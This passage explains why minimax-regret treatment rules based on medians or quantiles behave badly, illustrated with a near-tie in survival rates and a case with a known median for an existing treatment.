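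For example, suppose 50.1% of patients survive with a treatment and 49% survive without it. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the median is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. The survival rates are so close that a small sample will often favour the worse option. Suppose a doctor's method leads to the treatment for 60% of possible samples. A patient's overall chance of survival is then 49.66%, which is only 0.44 percentage points lower than if the doctor always gave the treatment. But the median is now 0, so the regret is 1, the largest possible.

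If the decision-maker already knows the relevant quantile for the existing treatment and has data only on a new one, the criterion does yield a recommendation, but it usually doesn't depend on the data. When the known quantile is above one half, the decision-maker should never adopt the new treatment, and when it is below one half, always adopting it is optimal. Suppose the existing treatment has a median score of 0.6. Rejecting the new one can lose at most 0.4, because no score is higher than 1, while any method that sometimes adopts it could lead to a loss of 0.6.

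These results assume that the decision-maker can't rule out any distribution of outcomes in advance and judges a method by its worst case. A doctor who knows that survival times vary smoothly around the median has less reason to worry about a slight difference between two treatments. For outcomes such as life or death, a doctor would do better to compare survival rates rather than medians.
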